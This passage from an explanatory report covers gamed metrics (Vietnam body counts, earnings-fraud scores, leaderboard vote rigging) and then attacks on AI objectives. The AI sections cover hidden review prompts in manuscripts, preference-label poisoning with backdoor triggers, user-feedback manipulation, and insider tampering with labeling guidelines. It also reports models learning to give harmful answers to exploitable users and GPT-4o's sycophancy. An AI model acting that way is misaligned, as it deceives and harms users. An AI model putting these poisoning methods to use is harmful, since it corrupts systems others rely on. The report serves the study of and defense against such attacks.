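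The more serious harm came from what units did to raise their counts. Officers generally held field commands for six or twelve months, which was too short to build up local government or public support. Askonas argues that the body count was the one number they could reliably affect, so they pursued the enemy and neglected that slower work. In Operation Speedy Express, a division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies. The Army promoted Ewell, even though the operation had infuriated the officials responsible for winning over the countryside by undoing years of their work.

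A number can also mislead when everyone reports it honestly. Moïse writes that in 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved away from places where they were more likely to find the enemy and into waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly.

Communist forces also affected the body count. They often carried away their dead, and they could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. An army would have reason to do both even if it had never heard of the body count, so neither is good evidence of an attack on the metric. But choosing when to fight undermined the goal behind the metric, which was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy replaced them. The United States could not rely on doing that if the enemy largely controlled its own rate of losses.

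### Enemy strength and the Hamlet Evaluation System

The number of enemy dead means little without an estimate of how many enemy soldiers remain, and MACV's commanders deliberately held that estimate down. By early 1967, as Moïse recounts, MACV's intelligence staff knew that their figures for guerrillas, militia and political workers were far too low. When the intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, prepared to correct them, Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. The lowest estimates that analysts could defend put the total well over 400,000, but the press had already been given a figure of 297,000. McChristian's successor told his officers that headquarters would accept nothing higher. That October MACV stopped counting the militias and political workers in its total, which fell to 235,852.

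The pressure soon affected the figures for North Vietnam's regular troops. On January 31, 1968, as communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, a surprise attack across South Vietnam, MACV put the number of these troops in the South at 55,744. It quietly raised the figure to 77,800 within a month and settled on 93,501 by July. The first estimate was only 60% of the last. Moïse thinks honest figures might have made people take warnings of an offensive more seriously. North Vietnam benefited from the false figures without having to falsify them itself.

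Officials inside the government knew about the dispute. CIA analysts waited for MACV to correct its numbers, and when it didn't, they argued for higher ones at a series of conferences in the summer of 1967. The public learned more in 1982, when one of MACV's analysts published an account titled "Being Ordered to Lie."

Figures for the South Vietnamese army were also unreliable. Some commanders listed soldiers who didn't exist and pocketed their pay. Westmoreland guessed that these made up 10% of the army's nominal strength, and another American estimated 20%. MACV also undercounted South Vietnamese combat deaths by leaving out men who reached medical care before they died. Correcting this raised the 1966 total from 9,469 to 11,953. The undercount seems to have been an honest mistake, but it encouraged American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share of the fighting.

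In January 1967, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, the US Mission Council in Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure control of the countryside. Each month, American district advisers graded every hamlet from A, for secure and well governed, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets under full communist control. Moïse identifies two biases that made the results overstate government control. Vietnamese and American officers whose careers benefited from good news often influenced the grades. The South Vietnamese government also did not always recognize communist-controlled communities as hamlets, so some were missing from the list.

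In a field study for the US Army, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) found instead that advisers "are not inflating their ratings." Only two of the forty advisers they interviewed reported pressure from South Vietnamese officials, and both said they had resisted it. Superiors denied using the grades to judge an adviser's performance. But advisers and superiors would have given these answers even if they were false.

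Pool and colleagues' comparison with their own analysts' ratings is more informative. Advisers and analysts agreed in 20 of 28 districts, the adviser was more favorable in seven, and the analyst was more favorable in one. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 7% of the time, which is weak evidence of upward bias in the advisers' ratings. But six of the seven more favorable ratings came from the 12 advisers without Vietnamese language training, and one came from the 16 who had it. None came from a district with a civilian adviser. These ratings seem more likely to result from advisers being unable to check what they were told than from lying to get promoted.

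Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. Pool and colleagues began their fieldwork in August 1967, when the system was only months old and just four of the 18 provincial headquarters they visited clearly emphasized it. They warned that if the grades became more prominent, superiors who knew little else about a district might begin to judge advisers by them. Moïse's assessment also covers later years, when inflation may have increased as the grades became more important, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

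The grades did respond to events. By Moïse's figures, the share of graded hamlets in the top three categories was 45% in January 1968, fell to 40% that May, after Tet, and reached 81% in January 1970. Fewer than 4% were in category A by then, because the government had prioritized gaining at least superficial control of as many hamlets as possible. Moïse still thinks the system was probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength.

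### Raising earnings while lowering a fraud score

An organization can protect a number that people want to push up by watching a second number that tends to worsen when someone fakes the first. For example, investors look at a company's earnings per share, which is its profit (after certain dividends) divided by its number of common shares. Regulators and analysts can also calculate the company's M-score, a widely used estimate of how likely it is to have manipulated its earnings. Business students used the M-score to flag Enron a year before the company collapsed.

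The M-score adds up eight ratios from a company's annual accounts, each with a published weight. The heaviest weight is on profit reported but not received in cash, as a share of total assets. A score of −2.50 suggests manipulation is unlikely, and a score above −1.78 suggests it is likely.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company could beat both measures at once. They simulated the manipulation on the accounts of 402 real companies with confirmed fraud, covering 979 years of reports in total. Accountants and a lawyer helped them decide which false entries would be realistic. The altered accounts still had to add up, and the simulation could change each entry by no more than a set percentage.

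When the program tried only to raise earnings, the fraud score usually rose too, and the program met both aims in 9 to 13% of company-years. Raff and colleagues did much better with a method that concentrated on whichever aim was lagging. The table shows how often it worked. Its last three columns are calculated by subtraction from their published totals.

| Largest change to any entry | Both aims met | Only higher earnings | Only a lower fraud score | Neither |
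|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 28% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 61% | 19% | 18% | 2% |
| 20% | 66% | 18% | 14% | 1% |
| 40% | 64% | 21% | 14% | 1% |

With the strictest limit, the manipulation achieved both aims about half the time and only one in nearly all the other cases. A company that could only raise its earnings would have looked at least as suspicious as before, which is how the second number is meant to work.

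The paper's summary says that in about half of cases a company could inflate its earnings by 100 to 200%, but the averages in its results are 33 to 58%. Raff and colleagues also calculate these percentages in an unusual way, dividing each change by the average size of the old and new figures. Tripled earnings therefore count as a 100% increase, and any change from a loss to a profit counts as exactly 200%, even if the profit is one dollar.

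On average, the fraud scores improved by at most 16%. A company that started at −1.5 would end up at about −1.75, which remains in the suspicious range, so it could meet both aims and still be detected. The simulation also had no auditor who could ask to see invoices or bank statements.

Raff and colleagues then added a second published fraud score. With changes of up to 20%, accounts designed to beat only the M-score met all three aims 37% of the time. When the program also took the second score into account, the figure was 62%. The extra check helped a lot when the attacker didn't anticipate it, but very little otherwise.

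### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

An attacker can try to manipulate an AI system's assessments by giving it instructions. Scientific journals and conferences rely on reviewers' assessments to choose sound work to publish, and some reviewers now get help from language models. In July 2025 the news magazine *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to these models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Some of the hidden text demanded a positive review, and some laid out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

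This is hostile manipulation by the party under review, and it uses the prompt injection described earlier. The attempts were real, but they may not have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added one of the hidden instructions to papers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to review them five times. The instruction was to be positive and leave out any negatives, but the model mentioned negatives anyway. It gave a positive review, but it had also given the same papers very high ratings without the instruction, so the test could not show that the instruction worked.

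That result is only mildly reassuring because the test covered one model, which is now old, and one crude instruction. *Publish to Perish* also raises the question of whether attackers could design more effective instructions. The result suggests a problem even without an attacker, since reviews from a model that gives nearly every paper a high rating are of little use to an editor who has to choose among them.

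Publishers have responded inconsistently. Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. A ban doesn't protect a journal from hidden instructions if reviewers use AI anyway. Authors can also remove the instructions before publication, so the published version may not reveal them.

### Rigging votes on an AI leaderboard

Organizations that buy or study AI models often consult public rankings they did not produce. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines how someone could move a chosen model up or down this ranking.

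The obvious approach, voting for the model whenever it appears, is slow. The site had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. An attacker would need to go through about 30,000 comparisons to cast 300 votes for the model.

A more efficient approach exploits the rating system. Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings gives each model's expected chance of winning. A model gains points when it does better than expected and loses points when it does worse. Suppose the attacker's model has 1,300 points, a rival has 1,303, and a vote between evenly matched models moves each rating by two points. If the attacker makes the rival lose twice to other models of about the same strength, the rival drops to about 1,299 and falls below the attacker's model, which took part in neither comparison.

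The researchers tested this on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes, well under 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's rank. They tried several defenses and concluded that the problem needed continued work. Because they simulated the attack, their results show that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it. If a developer rigged the ranking, it could mislead a hospital or bank that used the ranking to choose a model, even if the developer had never dealt with that organization.

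### What makes a number easy to move

Public rules help an attacker plan. Anyone can look up the weights in the fraud score and the method behind Elo ratings, and California's traders could study the ISO's payment rules. But public rules also let outsiders check the results, as the students who flagged Enron did. Secrecy would not have helped much in Vietnam, where officers only needed to know that their superiors wanted a high number.

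Inputs that take little effort to produce probably matter more. A vote takes a click, and reporting a fictional gas trade takes a phone call. A captured rifle is much harder to fake because someone may ask to see it. Moïse notes that in the early 1960s the figures for captured weapons were much more reliable than those for enemy losses. Real transactions can also be a cheap way to manipulate a number if the manipulator profits elsewhere. In one episode that FERC's staff analyzed, Enron moved the price of physical gas by only about ten cents per million British thermal units but earned more than $3 million because it held large financial contracts tied to that price.

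If the true outcome arrives late, a false number can affect decisions before anyone corrects it. Accounting fraud can take years to detect, and an officer on a six-month tour in Vietnam would usually be gone before anyone knew whether a district had become safer. A quick outcome helps only if someone compares it with the forecast and acts on the difference. Each time Enron invented demand, its absence could be seen within about a day, but the scheme kept working.

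The most common weakness in these cases is that the party being measured supplies the measurement. Traders reported prices they stood to profit from, companies write their own accounts, and battalion commanders counted the bodies on which their promotions depended. Askonas argues that the body count would have remained a valuable measure if MACV could have collected it in complete secrecy. FERC's staff recommended separating the two roles in the gas market. A company's risk management office, not its traders, would send prices to the publications, its chief risk officer would certify them, and regulators would be able to audit the data. Chatbot Arena formally separates the roles, but anyone can vote, so a developer can secretly vote on its own model.

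These cases can't show how often metrics get manipulated, since each is known either because someone exposed it or because researchers staged it. Independent measurement also would not have solved every problem. MACV's analysts had no stake in a low estimate of enemy strength, and their corrected figures were much closer to the truth, but their commander would not accept the figures.

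## Corrupting labels and user feedback

AI developers collect ratings from hired raters and from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. A training program then treats these ratings as evidence of what people want. If a rater marks the worse of two AI-written summaries as better, the program uses that rating as given, whereas a commander who received an inflated body count could doubt it. An attacker who changes enough ratings can change the finished model's goals without tampering with the model directly.

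### From a flipped label to a changed model

In the reward model formula given earlier, the gap between two texts' scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. Suppose ten raters compare two styles of patient summary for the hypothetical hospital. Style A lists every symptom, while style B sounds confident but leaves some out. Seven raters prefer A. The best-fitting scores therefore give A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. If an attacker flips three of the seven labels favoring A, B leads by 0.41 points instead.

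The supplier then trains the language model to write higher-scoring summaries without straying too far from its original behavior. A setting called τ controls how far it may stray. As Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, explain, the ideal result of this training is a model that writes each text with a frequency proportional to:

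(how often the original model wrote it) × e^(score / τ)

A small τ magnifies small gaps in score. The table assumes that the original model wrote A and B equally often and that τ is 0.1, the value in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments.

| Labels flipped | Recorded votes for A | A's lead in score | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 98% |
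| 2 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | −0.41 | 2% |

One flipped label hardly matters here, but three reverse the model's behavior. Real reward models also have to score texts that no rater has seen, so they rely on features that many texts share, such as length or tone. A flipped label on one patient's summary therefore changes the scores of other patients' summaries too. But honest labels on similar summaries offset this effect, so three flips among thousands of honest labels would change little.

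Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In theory both methods lead to the same ideal model, but experiments suggest that DPO is easier to corrupt.

### How many labels an attacker has to change

By 2024, researchers had shown that flipped labels could change a language model's behavior. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes two of the main results. An attack called RankPoison flipped preference labels so that the finished model wrote noticeably longer answers but otherwise behaved much the same. In one version, the long answers appeared only when a prompt began with a particular word. Security researchers call such a hidden behavior a backdoor, and they call the word or feature that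 sets it off a trigger. At the hospital, a trigger could be the name of a private clinic, which would make the summaries describe that clinic's patients as sicker than they are.

PoisonBench is a set of standard tests for attacks that poison preference data. Some of the attacks were meant to make a model mention a chosen brand or politician, and others to make it less helpful or more toxic when a trigger was present. Even small amounts of poisoned data affected the models. They also often responded to variations of a trigger that were not in their training data, which makes a backdoor harder to find by searching for one fixed word.

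Kusaka and colleagues asked how few labels an attacker would need to change. Their attacker is a rater who knows the whole labeled dataset and can change any label, but can't change the texts. Because texts share features, this attacker can sometimes get the same result with fewer changes. Suppose a reward model considers only length. Flipping one comparison between summaries of 50 and 80 words then pushes the model toward longer summaries about as much as flipping three comparisons between summaries that differ by ten words. The attacker can replace the three flips with the one and get the same reward model.

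In Kusaka and colleagues' idealized version of the attack, finding the smallest set of flips is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can solve it. They also derive upper and lower bounds on the number of flips needed. How many flips the method saves depends on the number of comparisons per feature, and on synthetic data the savings appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one. If the features stay fixed during training, corrupting a reward model with a richer set of features takes at least as many flips.

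Kusaka and colleagues then tested the method on real preference data and three language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They began with RankPoison, which flipped 5% of the labels, and used their method to reduce the number of flips.

| Dataset | Model | Increase in answer length, 5% flipped | Reduction in flips | Increase in length after the reduction |
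|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 8% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 30% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 20% | 127% |

The method could reduce the number of label flips, but this sometimes weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on the larger dataset, it flipped 30% fewer labels but had about half the effect. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, it did not reduce the number of flips. Even the reduced attacks each changed more than 3,000 labels, which is a lot for one dishonest rater but not for a group of raters or someone who can edit the stored labels.

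Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied what a single flip does under DPO. Training works by repeatedly computing a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters to fit the data better. For a simple class of models called log-linear, Yang and colleagues prove that flipping one label always changes the gradient by the same amount:

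change in gradient = o × β × (features of A − features of B)

Here o is +1 if the rater preferred A and −1 if they preferred B, and β is a training setting. Because the change doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, an attacker can add up the effects of many flips before training begins.

To make training end at a particular target model, the attacker's flips must cancel the gradient g that the honest data would produce at that target. Yang and colleagues limit the size of the features so that no flip can contribute more than 2β, so the attacker needs at least |g| / 2β flips. A target farther from what honest raters taught the model usually has a larger g and takes more flips to reach.

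They also give a condition under which no set of K flips can succeed:

(|g| − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest change that any one flip can make, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and μ measures how closely the two most similar changes line up, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for parallel. With ten flips, B = 1 and ε = 0, the condition rules out only targets with |g| above 10 when μ is 1, but all those above about 4.4 when μ is 0.1. A varied set of comparisons is therefore easier to protect than one in which many comparisons test the same thing.

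In small experiments with 50 or 401 comparisons, Yang and colleagues chose seven or ten labels to flip and defined the target as the model those flips would produce. They checked whether their algorithms could find the flips. In a test with 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven. This shows that an attacker can sometimes find a small set of damaging flips if one exists, but the experiments give little evidence of how often one exists for a goal that a real attacker would choose. They also used a simple log-linear model rather than a full language model.

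### Poison at more than one stage of training

Developers usually train a language model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. The data for the two stages may come from different suppliers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when an attacker corrupts both stages. The attacker's goal was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This attacker needs more access than a dishonest rater has, because planting the trigger means changing the prompts as well as the labels.

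The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests, and poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Honest preference training then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would probably conclude that the problem was gone.

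It was only dormant. The next table shows results for the smallest model, with DPO as the preference training.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference labels flipped | Harmful answers when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Training with a separate reward model was harder to corrupt than DPO. Flipping 5% of the preference labels had almost no effect by itself, but it let the earlier backdoor survive in the larger models if 2% of the refusal examples were also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion," since each attack looks harmless when tested alone. The term fits the reward-model results better than the DPO results, where flipping 1.5% of the labels was enough on its own.

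Clean data can still offer some protection. In a three-stage version, a round of DPO on clean data largely suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and a corrupted reward model afterward could not revive it. A backdoor planted during the DPO stage was more durable.

### Ratings from ordinary users

The attackers described so far needed access to training data, which raters and data suppliers have but the public usually doesn't. Some developers also train on user feedback, which anyone with an account can provide. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user could change a shared model for everyone using only prompts and ratings.

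Such a user can't write the model's answers, but those answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a prompt makes the model produce a false answer some of the time, the user can give that answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. Training on these ratings makes the false answer more likely and can also affect the model's answers to other people.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time and the poisoned model 65%. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the attack.

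Diluting the bad ratings did not help much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest feedback on unrelated topics doesn't counteract the false ratings because it contains nothing that contradicts them.

However, random guessing on a two-choice question would give 50%, so a rate of 65% is only 15 points above chance. The attack was also much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the standard tests, its answers about the invented animal and the financial news went back to normal. It gave false answers only when Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, and then just 16% of the time. They also report that the attack works under DPO, but their figures are only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

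Computer code was the worrying exception. After the standard attack, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it's easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. If so, attacks on an organization's objectives may be easier than attacks on a model's knowledge, because changing an objective often means changing which familiar behavior the model favors. For example, a model that writes summaries for a hospital already knows how to sound reassuring, so an attacker might only need to make it favor that tone.

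Training on user ratings can also go wrong when nobody intends harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments in which a model with 8 billion parameters learned to recognize the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. The model gave those users harmful answers and behaved normally with the rest, so average ratings would not have revealed the problem.

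### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product also had no attacker. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

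The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Other changes in the same update, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

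OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The system's optimization target had drifted from this stated goal, which is a loss of objective coherence. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released it, which it later called "the wrong call."

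This is the company's own account, and outside reporting is harsher. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimized the chatbot to increase usage. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Those figures concern ChatGPT's agreeableness in general and don't measure the harm from this one update.

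The episode shows that user ratings can help change a leading commercial model and the change can get past the developer's tests. It doesn't show that a small hostile group could do the same. The ratings came from ordinary users of a product with about 500 million weekly users, many of whom shared a mild preference for agreement. An attacker would have to produce a comparable signal or target a topic that few other people rate.

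### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding honest data can make data poisoning worse. They studied fine-tuning examples rather than preference labels, but their result casts doubt on the assumption that a large dataset will drown out a few bad entries.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of such an instruction. They trained another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time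 when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Similar effects appeared in other settings:

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated bird names | Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a test | Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
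| Mislabeled images of handwritten digits | Other digits misread as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rates in the table are for inputs that contained the trigger, such as the name Michael or a white patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally. An untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt as in the third row, so the poisoned examples had little effect by themselves.

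Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, every example is a number list and every example mentions Michael, so nothing shows which of the two goes with German. Training tends to attribute the German to the number lists, which never come up in normal conversation. Clean lists without Michael rule out that explanation and leave the name as the likely cause. The proposed formula for the share of the behavior that the model learns is:

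L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. If q is 1, L rises to 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

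The results are mostly consistent with this. The model no longer used German when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, or when they removed the names from every example. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behavior. But with enough poisoned examples, the other language model they tested learned to use German without any clean data, which the formula doesn't explain.

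A supplier's data can look harmless when a developer tests it alone, but create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with similar data from other suppliers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as a supplier's distinctive template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

### How far the results apply to leading laboratories

Leading laboratories filter their data, which should catch crude attacks, but researchers have only partly tested this defense. Clarke and colleagues filtered out everything except correctly formatted lists of numbers, and the German still got through. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image generators designed to survive checks on the labels. Honest raters choose the better of two ordinary-looking images, but the attacker has subtly altered the preferred one so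 that the reward model detects something people can't see. The attack succeeded up to 96.88% of the time, though this version required knowledge of the software that the reward model uses to interpret images. Duan and colleagues argue that their images would pass common quality checks, but they didn't test whether an AI rater would also choose the altered image. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial developers may have private safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

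Developers can also change the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a form of DPO designed to tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. More radically, developers can replace human preferences with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. But an attacker can still corrupt the training tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by adding about 200 poisoned tasks, without altering the automatic checker. Automatic checks are also hard to write for many jobs. For example, no program can simply verify that a patient summary emphasizes the right symptoms, so a supplier would still need human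 judgment or a model trained on it.

The objection about scale is the least tested. The largest model in the label-flipping experiments above had 13 billion parameters, and the datasets were much smaller than a leading laboratory could collect. Larger datasets are safer if an attacker must corrupt a certain share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples, but the evidence on this conflicts. Clarke and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. They also cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who could not create a backdoor that worked for all requests without poisoning at least about 5% of the preference data. Yang and colleagues report a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who can only add comparisons must add a number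 that grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Corrupting 5% of a dataset of one million comparisons would mean corrupting 50,000 labels, a very different task from planting 250 documents. Part of the conflict may arise because the attacks try to change different things. Honest data seldom mentions a rare trigger phrase or an invented animal, so adding more of it does little to correct a false association. But honest raters constantly give evidence about broad qualities such as length, helpfulness or urgency, and an attacker has to outweigh that evidence. If so, a large dataset protects an organization's general objective much better than it protects the treatment of one clinic, product or kind of patient.

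## Insiders who change what a system is told to want

Someone who writes the raters' instructions could corrupt tens of thousands of labels by changing one sentence, which would otherwise take many dishonest raters. The writer and the raters would all be insiders, people with legitimate access who use it against the organization's goals. Insiders may work for a contractor or supplier instead of the organization.

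Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suggest in *AI Integrity* that developers probably vet preference data and example answers less strictly than they vet text from the public internet, and may underestimate the risk from insiders. They rate an insider attack on a leading AI model as "moderately likely," but less likely than an attack by a hostile state, although states may also recruit insiders.

### One annotator and one guideline

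Suppose the hospital's supplier employs 200 annotators and gives them equal workloads. Three annotators chosen at random mark each past visit "urgent" or "not urgent," and the majority decides. Honest annotators are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of one another. If all three are honest, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of visits.

Now suppose that one annotator always votes for the wrong label. This person votes on 3 in 200 visits, or 1.5%. The vote changes the outcome only when the other two annotators disagree (18% of the time) and an honest annotator in the same place would have been right (90%):

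0.015 × 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.00243, or about 0.24% of visits

Among 100,000 visits, that adds 243 wrong labels to about 2,800 honest mistakes. The supplier could also identify this annotator easily. Two honest annotators agree on 82% of visits, but the hostile one would agree with an honest colleague on only 10%. An annotator who voted wrongly only on one kind of patient, who made up 2% of visits, would be much harder to spot because their agreement rate would be about 81%. But this annotator would change only about five labels.

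An insider can change far more labels by editing the annotators' guidelines. Suppose 5% of visits are urgent cases of chest pain in patients under 40, and someone adds a line telling annotators to mark these as not urgent. If the annotators follow the new line as accurately as they followed the old ones, the majority will apply it to 97.2% of those visits. That changes 4,860 labels, 20 times as many as the lone annotator could change. The annotators would still agree with each other 82% of the time, so a check on agreement would not reveal the change.

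A lone hostile annotator has more influence in a small group. If only six of the 200 can judge heart cases, each votes on half of them, and a hostile one can change the outcome in about 8% of all heart cases. Ten colluding annotators would change about 2.9% of all labels, nearly 12 times as many as one would, because two of them sometimes vote on the same visit.

Assuming independent errors is unrealistic, since people tend to get the same hard cases wrong. If everyone is instead right on the easiest 80% of visits and guesses on the rest, each annotator is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on 10% of visits. One hostile annotator changes only 0.075% of outcomes, all on hard cases.

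### Which positions have the most influence

The table ranks six positions by how much of the system's objective one person could change, from least to most. The order is based on what each job normally controls, and it may differ between organizations.

| Position | What this person can change | How far the change reaches | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | Their own votes | About 0.24% of labels in the example | Other votes and agreement checks |
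| Quality reviewer | The final label on the items they review, and which annotators get good marks | Every item they review | A second reviewer |
| Author of the labeling guidelines | The definitions that all annotators apply | A whole category of cases | Annotators or clients who question the wording |
| Supplier's manager | Who labels what, which guidelines they receive, and what the client hears about quality | Everything the supplier delivers | The client's own checks of the labels |
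| Engineer who edits instructions or reward rules | The text or score that steers the system | Potentially every user | Code review and records of changes |
| Executive who sets targets | What counts as success, and who approves changes | The whole chain | The board, regulators, or staff who object |

A reviewer who makes the final decision on 1% of visits could change nearly 1% of the labels, about four times as many as the hostile annotator could. The supplier's manager ranks above the guidelines' author because the manager can send annotators a different version of the guidelines and then vouch for the results.

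The danger an insider poses depends on how hard their changes are to undo, as well as how many users they reach. An engineer's edit to a chatbot's instructions can affect every user at once, but the company can undo it just as quickly. Corrupted labels have no effect until someone trains a model on them, but removing their effect may require retraining the model. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives and junior engineers. Executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers get less attention, yet they handle the training data and the model's weights directly.

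The law may deter some insiders less than others. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model through authorized access.

### The people who label the data

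A large and varied workforce labels data for AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work on the side. Someone in the last group could conceivably have an employer with an interest in how a model treats its products.

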